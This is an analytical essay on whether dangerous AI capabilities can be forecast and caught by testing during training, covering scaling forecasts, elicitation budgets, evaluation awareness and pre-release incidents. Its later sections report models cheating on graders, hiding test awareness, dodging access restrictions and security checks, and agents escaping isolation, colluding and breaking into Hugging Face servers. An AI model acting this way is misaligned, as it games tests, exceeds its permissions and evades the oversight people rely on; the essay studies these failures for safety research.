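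The tasks they tried to predict included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, two of the examples Anderljung and colleagues had used to show that abilities arrive unpredictably. When they plotted dozens of models, the sudden jumps became steep but smooth curves. For these two tasks, they fitted the curve to models trained with no more computation than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then tested it on 30 larger ones. They could often forecast where the curve would steepen, using only models that did slightly better than chance. Forecasts based on training computation alone were much worse.

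Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts matched the results well. Forecasts made from the scores of weaker models also matched GPT-4's performance well when it worked as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal.

This is strong evidence against the 2023 examples, and it weakens the premise they supported. But the method needs at least a few models that have begun to do the task, as well as the new model's actual or estimated scores on standard benchmarks. A developer with an unfamiliar design won't have those scores or a good estimate of them until it has trained a model with that design. The method may be best suited to checkpoints, where developers could use a few quick benchmarks to decide which of the more demanding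 danger tests to run first.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an approach by Zhang and colleagues, who look for simpler "proxy tasks" on which small models' results correlate with an ability that appears later. The review reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

### Signals inside the network

Naidu and colleagues found traces of an ability inside small networks before the ability showed in the networks' answers. To make a forecast from such a trace, a researcher has to know what to look for. The best-understood case is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. It relies on a previous-token head, which records which token came just before each position.

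The order in which previous-token heads and induction heads form is well documented. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Previous-token heads formed first. Every model with more than one layer then changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads formed.

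In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the first component to predict the second. He trained 30 two-layer models on an invented language with identical settings and different random starts. He also trained 15 models that could never learn to copy, because either their text contained no repetition or they had only one layer. An alarm went off when a model's attention to the previous token passed a fixed level.

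The alarms went off in almost the same order as the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median warning came 975 steps ahead, about 15 per cent of the training. No model that was unable to copy set off the alarm. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models just as well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

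The correlation slightly overstates how well the method works. All 30 models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing step 6,525 for every model would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. The alarm did considerably better, giving a 300-step window that contained the step at which the ability appeared for all 15 models Howe had held back. With the rule fixed in advance, it was also right for all 10 models of a different width and 9 of 10 trained on a different language.

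Howe then looked for cases where his rule would fail. He invented a language in which attention to the previous token was useful in itself, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could never learn to copy. Requiring an early sign of copying behaviour as well removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. The proportion stayed roughly constant, with the alarm coming about 84 per cent of the way to the ability. A rule based on this proportion then succeeded on five new models.

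In the first set of models, copying improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of that improvement could not be used to predict when the jump would come. This was one of the lesser results, but it should worry anyone who relies on tests of behaviour.

Howe is the only author, ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card, and recorded his predictions in his own public repository rather than with an independent registry. The study covers one ability in tiny models. He found the same order of events in three families of public models, but each configuration had only one training run, so he could not use them to test whether the alarm predicts differences between runs. Howe acknowledges obstacles to using the alarm on a frontier model. Its developer has one run and no set of blocked models for measuring false alarms. More importantly, researchers don't know what precedes the ability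 to plan a cyber-attack, as they do for an induction head.

### Forecasting by the calendar

Companies often keep the size and training computation of their frontier models secret, so outside forecasters have used release dates instead. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. The method they chose for their own forecasts uses a release date to estimate the best model's Elo rating at that time, a chess-style rating based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. It then converts that rating into a benchmark score using an S-shaped curve.

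For the best models at each date, this method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. A combined benchmark average like the one Ruan and colleagues used had a lower error of 8.2 points, but too few frontier models had the scores needed to calculate it. An intermediate step did not always help, since predicting Elo from training computation gave an error of 19.7.

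In February 2025 the team forecast that in January 2026 agents would solve 54 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a simple set-up and 87 per cent with the best available one. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they forecast 55 and 66 per cent. The accuracy figures above don't directly apply to these forecasts, because those figures come from benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, not from tests of agents.

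The gap between the two software figures is larger than the method's typical error. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems when Pimpale and colleagues gave it a few basic tools, and 62.2 per cent in the best public set-up. Forecasting an agent's score therefore partly means forecasting how much effort people will put into elicitation. The team also left out the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, and warned that this might make their forecasts too low.

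Benchmarks with a maximum score stop being informative once models approach it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. If that length doubles at regular intervals, a forecaster can extend the trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has applied the same idea to cyber-security.

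The institute first estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Revisions of this size matter a great deal to anyone planning ahead. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or two years at the first rate and 14 months at the second. A government that had prepared for the first date would have been ten months late. (METR's newest results are hard to score, so they are a poor check on whether its own trend has held.)

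The institute correctly forecast the direction of change but underestimated its speed, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. A trend over time also describes the best model anyone has built by a given date, so it gives a company only a rough idea of what its own next model will do. An acceleration shows up in the trend only after the models that caused it have been built.

### What each method needs to know first

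How far ahead a method can see depends largely on how much of the ability is already visible.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Range in successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Power law for pass rates (OpenAI) | Small models that sometimes succeed | 1,000 times the computation |
| PassUntil (Hu and colleagues) | Rare successes and an automatic check | About 2.6 times the computation |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Hundreds of examples of the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation |
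| Observational scaling laws (Ruan and colleagues) | Some models slightly above chance, and benchmark scores for the new one | Models released up to four months later |
| Internal precursor (Howe) | A known component that forms first | The last sixth of the time before the ability appears |

Loss is the easiest quantity to forecast, followed by performance on tasks that small models already complete sometimes. For tasks on which every model still scores at chance, the range over which forecasts have been tested falls from a thousandfold to about fourfold at best. In those cases the first premise, as stated in 2023, is too strong, because smaller models allow some prediction, though perhaps not far enough ahead to cover the next generation.

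All five methods require someone to choose a task first. OpenAI needed programming problems, Snell's team needed training examples, and Howe needed to know that he was looking for induction. None could have forecast an ability that nobody had thought to test. Howe also tried a more general signal, a statistical property of the network that did not depend on labelled examples of the task. In networks learning simple image and arithmetic tasks, it at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. When he repeated the test on new runs, it gave false alarms, and he found that it had been responding largely to changes he had made to the training.

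Forecasts of general ability offer some help in preparing for abilities that nobody has thought to test for. If most benchmark scores rise and fall together, a developer who expects a large increase in their average can also expect new abilities, and can set aside more time and more varied testers for that model. Forecasting a specific ability would still require someone to think of it and write a test for it first.

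## Whether tests can miss a capability that is present

A test can miss an ability even when testers look for it. Suppose a model fails a test that asks it to break into a simulated company network. It may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but need a tool the testers didn't provide or more time than they allowed. It may also have been able to do the task but refused, or cheated in a way the testers marked as a failure. The score is zero in every case, but only a model that lacks the skill would be useless to an attacker.

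The second premise of the 2023 argument is that an ability can be present without anyone noticing it. This is true whenever testers mistake one of the other cases for a lack of skill. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, treats a claim about a model's abilities as only a claim about the test set-up if it doesn't say how those abilities were elicited.

### What a finished model can still gain

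GPT-3's users took nine months to discover step-by-step prompting, and it was only one of many ways to get more out of a model without another main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, analysed 14 of them and tried to put them on a common scale. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with computation C and measure its score with the technique. Then estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. The gain is

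compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the far larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the fine-tuning improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

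| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 | None | 10 times higher |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
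| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. One generation of models might use ten times the computation of the last, so on the right kind of task a cheap technique could provide most of the improvement expected from a new generation. Far more people can afford such a technique than can afford to train a frontier model, and a developer can't stop them from applying it to a model whose weights are public.

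The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the inventors of a technique may have chosen benchmarks on which it does well. When extra training hardly helps with a task, any other improvement looks enormous by comparison. One estimate for mathematics was 1.2 million, and the team thought some figures of this kind were implausible. The gains are also usually narrower than those from more training; giving a model a calculator, for example, does not improve its chemistry.

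These estimates are also out of date. Reasoning systems now write out their working unprompted, and any competent tester in 2026 would try giving the model tools. More recent measurements examine a simpler limit, how long testers let the model work.

### How much a larger budget reveals

An agent attempting a long task reads and writes tokens until it finishes or reaches a cap. Caps keep tests affordable, and they used to hide little of what a model could do, because older models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, reported that this had changed. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's hacking tasks only after it raised the cap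 from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Attempts under the higher cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a petty criminal could easily afford. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds once in 20 tries costs $200 per success, though someone who saw only its 5 per cent success rate might think it too unreliable to worry about.

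Token caps distort results most on the hardest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the best current models succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks about 2 hours long when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours long when given 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, so a low cap can hide how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are.

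Cyber-security may be an unusually bad case. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, compares seven benchmarks and reports that raising inference compute beyond the usual budgets helped much more on some than on others.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
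| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On 71 hacking exercises, though, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. Extra computation seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. It should help less where feedback is slow or unclear, as in much of laboratory biology. In the hacking exercises, the testers told the models whether each attempt had succeeded, which a real attacker usually finds out as well.

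More computation when answering can also make up for less training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation per answer to perform as well. This works only up to a point, because every group of models the paper examined eventually stopped improving as computation per answer increased, and those with more training did better at any given amount. Even so, a developer that chooses which models to test by training computation alone could fail to test one that becomes dangerous when run with enough computation.

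### Eleven hours, or more than 270

A generous budget doesn't help if testers can't tell what the results mean. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, which is METR's usual measure. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

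| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if they had never happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR called none of these estimates robust. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Throwing out the attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. The ambiguity also matters for comparisons with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI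 model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide but usable range of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the developer's account and the forecasts, both of which the test was meant to check. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

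### Models that recognise a test

Testers can see cheating in the record of what a model did, but it is harder to tell whether the model has recognised that it is being tested and whether this has changed its behaviour. They usually search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. The share of test situations that the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent. The share in which it mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so a tester who relied on such remarks would have thought that awareness was declining.

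Results from other models also suggest that they recognise tests more often than they say so. Anthropic describes this awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as significant and "not always verbalized". According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Mythos Preview, that model's internal activity alone suggested awareness in 6.5 per cent of conversation turns, while the model put it into words in about 1 per cent. Reading models' reasoning may also be getting less useful. OpenAI has acknowledged that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

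Models' awareness of being tested also changes during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tracked it through the training stages of OLMo3, an open model family. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of answers showing at least a hint of awareness was 0.9 per cent after pre-training and 6.1 per cent in the finished reasoning model. A probe of the network's internals could partly separate test questions from ordinary conversations even before post-training, and did so better after supervised fine-tuning. But the questions that gave the strongest probe signal were generally not the ones where the model expressed awareness in its answer. The probe may also have picked up differences of style, because benchmark questions don't read much like real users' messages.

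Donnelly and colleagues tested whether researchers could detect a model's awareness of being tested when its reasoning doesn't mention it. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading a network's internal activity, without giving the methods the sign's meaning. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

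The model added the sign to 99.7 per cent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and to none on AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. Danger tests that resemble real work might therefore be harder to recognise than exams. The sign probably missed some cases of test awareness, though, because before this training 14 per cent of the model's HarmBench answers had included a suspicion that it was being tested.

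Most of this research asks whether models behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and OpenAI found in 2025 that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while Anthropic reported only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. Such effects are a serious problem for tests of how a model tends to behave, but they matter less for tests of what it can do, because a model that recognises a test can still try its best. However, a model might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, and evaluators could not tell from a low score alone whether it really lacked the ability.

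### What a failed test can establish

Shevlane and colleagues warned that failing a test doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Repeated failure doesn't show this either. Suppose a model fails 60 independent attempts in a row. If its true success rate were 5 per cent, the chance of this would be less than 5 per cent (0.95^60), so testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But that conclusion applies only to one model with one set of tools, one budget and one way of asking. More attempts of the same kind would make the estimate for that set-up more precise, but wouldn't show how often the model would succeed in a different one. The score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do.

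AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show how easily a reader could confuse the two. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to cross first. McFadyen and colleagues note that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the whole attack. The earlier version may not have had the whole ability, since the model had changed in between, but anyone who took its failure to mean that industrial systems were safe from it would have been wrong within months.

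A high score can also be a lower bound on a model's ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking exercises, so the exercises could no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if the testers tried hard to draw it out. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model solves more tasks as its budget grows. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a real limit than one that was still rising when the test ended. Even a flat curve can mislead, however, because a model that no longer benefits from one kind of help may still benefit from another. On HealthBench, extra tokens beyond the usual budget added almost nothing, but letting models submit several answers and counting the best raised the share that passed a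 fixed mark by 14 points.

Fine-tuning is a more demanding check. It takes little compute compared with the original training, and the gain in mathematics from fine-tuning on scientific papers suggests it can be powerful. If a model still fails at a task after training on hundreds of good worked solutions, most attackers would probably be unable to make it succeed. Fine-tuning may teach the ability instead of uncovering it. This hardly matters if the model's weights are public or stolen, because an attacker can fine-tune it too. But if people can reach the model only through the company's own service, the test could make the danger look greater than it is.

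Trying harder can also bring back the problem METR had. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in a test more often when they reason for longer, although the effect differed a lot between models. So more effort makes a failure more informative, but it may also produce more results that nobody can interpret.

Strong elicitation makes a negative result useful if the testers say how hard they tried. The result can then support a claim such as "a skilled team with $10,000, a month and today's techniques would probably fail". That may be enough for a company that can withdraw access or add safeguards when someone finds a better technique. It's much less reassuring for a company about to publish a model's weights, because the company would also have to be right about next year's techniques. Davidson and colleagues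 suggested allowing for future techniques by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability that testers consider dangerous.

### Abilities nobody thought to test

All of these remedies, whether more tokens, better tools or fine-tuning, require a tester to decide first what the model should try to do, and Anderljung and colleagues called it "nearly impossible" to test for everything. One of their examples, a flaw rather than a skill, came to light years after GPT-3's release, when a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction in a way nobody had documented. No sensible list of tests would have included that string, and running the listed tests with a larger budget would not have revealed the flaw.

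The second premise is therefore well supported for abilities outside the list. A clean set of results can't show whether a model has them, however good the elicitation was. Testers can reduce this gap by reading what the model did as well as its score. METR set out to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could finish. By reading the attempts, it also learned that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the system testing it.

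## Whether harm can come before public release

In July 2026, a month after METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate test measured the hacking ability of agents running on that model and on another that OpenAI never intended to release. During the test, the agents broke into a different company's servers.

The third premise of the 2023 argument is that a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it, or that the release can be impossible to undo. If harm came only after release, a developer could wait until training was over to test for danger.

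In 2023 there was little direct evidence that an AI model could cause harm before its public release. Anderljung and colleagues cited LLaMA as a real case of model weights that nobody could recall, but for theft they relied on a comparison with other valuable digital property. Shevlane and colleagues had only an imagined case and a minor real one of harm inside a company or during a test. OpenAI has since reported unreleased models acting against its wishes in training, in testing and in internal use, but the 2023 argument about theft still rests on analogy.

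### Why theft and open release call for early tests

A model could be stolen before its release, as governments and lone criminals have stolen other digital assets of comparable value. Anderljung and colleagues expected more capable thieves to target models as models became more useful and harder to build. Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people could misuse a stolen model than could afford to make one. A thief could also fine-tune a stolen checkpoint so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

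A developer needs to know early how closely to guard a model. Suppose a training run lasts four months and better security takes three months to install. If the developer tests only the finished model and finds a dangerous ability, the model will spend three months under protection the developer knows is too weak. If a test after the first month shows the ability developing, the developer can start installing the better security then and have it ready when training ends.

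Mistakes are even harder to correct after an open release. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They took the resulting model, Alpaca, offline because of concerns about its cost and safety, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that the instructions for making it remained public. They also found that other developers commonly matched a newly announced result within one or two years, so even a company that keeps its weights secret may only delay others from building a similar model.

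Earlier tests also help a company interpret a borderline result. A score just below the danger threshold is more worrying if it rose steeply over the last few checkpoints than if it had been level for months. This difference matters especially to a company about to publish the weights, because it can't take them back if the test turns out to have underestimated the model.

### An unreleased model at work inside OpenAI

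OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work unsupervised for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. After OpenAI began limited, monitored use of the model within the company, it misbehaved in ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access.

In one case, OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task taken from a public contest, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model found a good method but followed the contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's. It spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, then published the method on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six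 later record-breaking entries cite it, including one submitted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The leak did no real damage and may have helped the contestants. But OpenAI could not make the method secret again, even though it had not released the model that found it. Closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had published something dangerous.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around it and was open about doing so. In response, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks.

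OpenAI's own staff discovered what its tests had missed by using the model under supervision, which is consistent with the 2023 paper. But this also means that staff learn some things about a model only after it has access to real systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the conduct behind the attack to training runs in May.

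| Date in 2026 | Stage | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Training | Used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file |
| By 26 May | Training | Reached the internet from tasks that were meant to be offline |
| 26 June to 4 July | ExploitGym test | Took control of a shared OpenAI service, which then failed under the load |
| 11 to 13 July | ExploitGym test | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code |
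| 19 July | Separate test of another unreleased model | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters |

An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, running without its usual safeguards. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

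Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out that investigation for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent that had cheated to get them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

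Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models four days later. Hugging Face therefore discovered the harm before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI was running the test.

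The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the events in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the evidence for those comes mainly from OpenAI. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, studied a period that the company had chosen, and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, which also had the right to remove non-public information from their report.

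Other companies have had similar incidents. According to The Decoder, METR said that Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies.

### Stopping the model

OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and those on call decided they didn't need to halt it. After the service failed on 4 July, the security team removed the agents' access and fixed the known weaknesses, but the managers in charge did not understand why the messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

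Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it moved faster. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Two days later it ended all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family still in use and shut that down too. A company that can overlook a copy of a model on its own computers can't expect to recall every copy from other people's computers.

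In August, OpenAI began a broader pause, suspending reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two separate reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about the hacking ability of the company's forthcoming model Astra. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Smaller runs, research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). This is close to what Shevlane and colleagues had advised for a pause.

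The pause shows that a leading developer can interrupt training at considerable cost. It is weak evidence that periodic tests would prompt such a decision in time, because the part involving Hugging Face came after an actual attack.

### Misconduct and unforeseen ability

These incidents show beyond reasonable doubt that a model can cause harm before public release, at least on a modest scale, which is the first half of the third premise. An unreleased model damaged another company's security. The harm was far less severe than what Shevlane and colleagues called extreme, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

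The attack also confirmed that a test can itself cause harm, a hazard the 2023 paper had named. ExploitGym is the kind of danger test that the paper called for, and OpenAI was trying to run it well. It had removed safeguards and given some agents very large reasoning budgets so that the results would show the models' full ability. This stronger elicitation made the test more dangerous, because the agents that reasoned for longest were also the most likely to join the unauthorised exchange of messages.

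Faulty questions made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An impossible question on an ordinary benchmark only lowers everyone's score, but here it gave persistent agents with hacking skills a reason to look for another way to pass. A developer that tests every checkpoint will take this risk each time unless it also improves the tests and the environment they run in.

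The incidents are much weaker evidence for the first premise, that a model can gain an ability nobody could have predicted. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability because it thought its models might have some, and it had deliberately trained the research model to persist and collaborate. It mainly failed to anticipate how the model would use these abilities. The contest entry on GitHub is harder to classify. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, and OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, but an outsider can't tell how much of the earlier models' failure was due to a lack of skill and how much to giving up.

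The best candidate for an unforeseen ability is what the agents could do as a group. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test of one isolated agent would have underestimated what hundreds could do by sharing their discoveries. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that the attack had surprised her. But nobody has shown that smaller or earlier models gave no sign of this ability, and OpenAI's review found agents improvising ways to communicate during training.

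### Would better isolation be enough?

A critic could accept all this and still conclude that OpenAI needed a more secure test environment, not earlier tests. The agents did harm because they escaped the environment, and a secure one would have protected Hugging Face whatever the model could do. Testing earlier in the same environment might only have caused the break-in sooner. OpenAI's later experiments also support this view. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

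The critic is right that a developer should secure the environment before giving a model with hacking skills a reason to escape. Shevlane and colleagues recommended isolation as well as testing. They listed the model itself among the possible threats to a developer's security, and called for tight control of its network access and a way to disable it quickly.

But how secure the environment needs to be depends on what the model can do. OpenAI had tested its environment and thought it adequate, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. It had chosen its controls based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and a developer has no good way to choose controls without some estimate of the model's hacking ability. This seems circular, because the developer needs a secure environment to test that ability safely, but testing at short intervals makes the problem manageable.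 If the last checkpoint could not escape and the next has had only a little more training, the developer can add a safety margin and test again. A developer that waits for the finished model has to estimate the effect of all the training at once.

Isolation also doesn't show how a model's conduct is changing. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on, and that the most serious unauthorised messages between agents had increased sharply. A review during the run might have caught both trends before July, but it would not have had the monitoring that OpenAI later tuned to recognise the behaviour seen in the attack. A developer that tested only for dangerous abilities could also have missed these trends, because they were signs of misconduct rather than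 ability.

Isolation alone is hardest to rely on when a company uses a model internally. The company can cut a hacking test off from the internet, but engineers who want a model to work on their code have to give it access to that code. They can limit what the model can change and monitor what it does, but they need to know what it is capable of to set sensible limits.

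## How testing at intervals works

Engineers can set limits on a model during training only if someone keeps testing what it can do. The fourth premise of the 2023 argument is that tests at intervals can reveal a dangerous ability early enough for the developer to act. Shevlane and colleagues proposed such tests but left the details open. That September, Anthropic (2023) published a Responsible Scaling Policy with a timetable for tests, a safety margin and instructions for responding to a bad result.

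### The procedure

In outline, the developer does six things:

1. Choose a danger threshold.
2. Set a warning threshold some way below it.
3. Fix the interval between tests, in computation, in time or in both.
4. Run each test with thorough elicitation.
5. Compare the result with the warning threshold.
6. If the model has reached the warning, put the safeguards in place or stop training until they are ready.

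A danger threshold usually starts as a description. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model could count as "high" risk in cyber-security by finding and exploiting valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Someone then has to turn the description into tasks and a score. To test for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided, Anthropic drew up a list of tasks and set the threshold at an overall success rate of 50 per cent. Setting these thresholds involves a lot of guesswork, and OpenAI called its own levels speculative.

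Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted testers to try hard to draw out a model's capabilities. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if extra work costing less than 1 per cent of the model's training cost could make it dangerous. OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse. To save effort, Anthropic's testers could start with a simple multiple-choice test and go on to more demanding tests only if the model did well.

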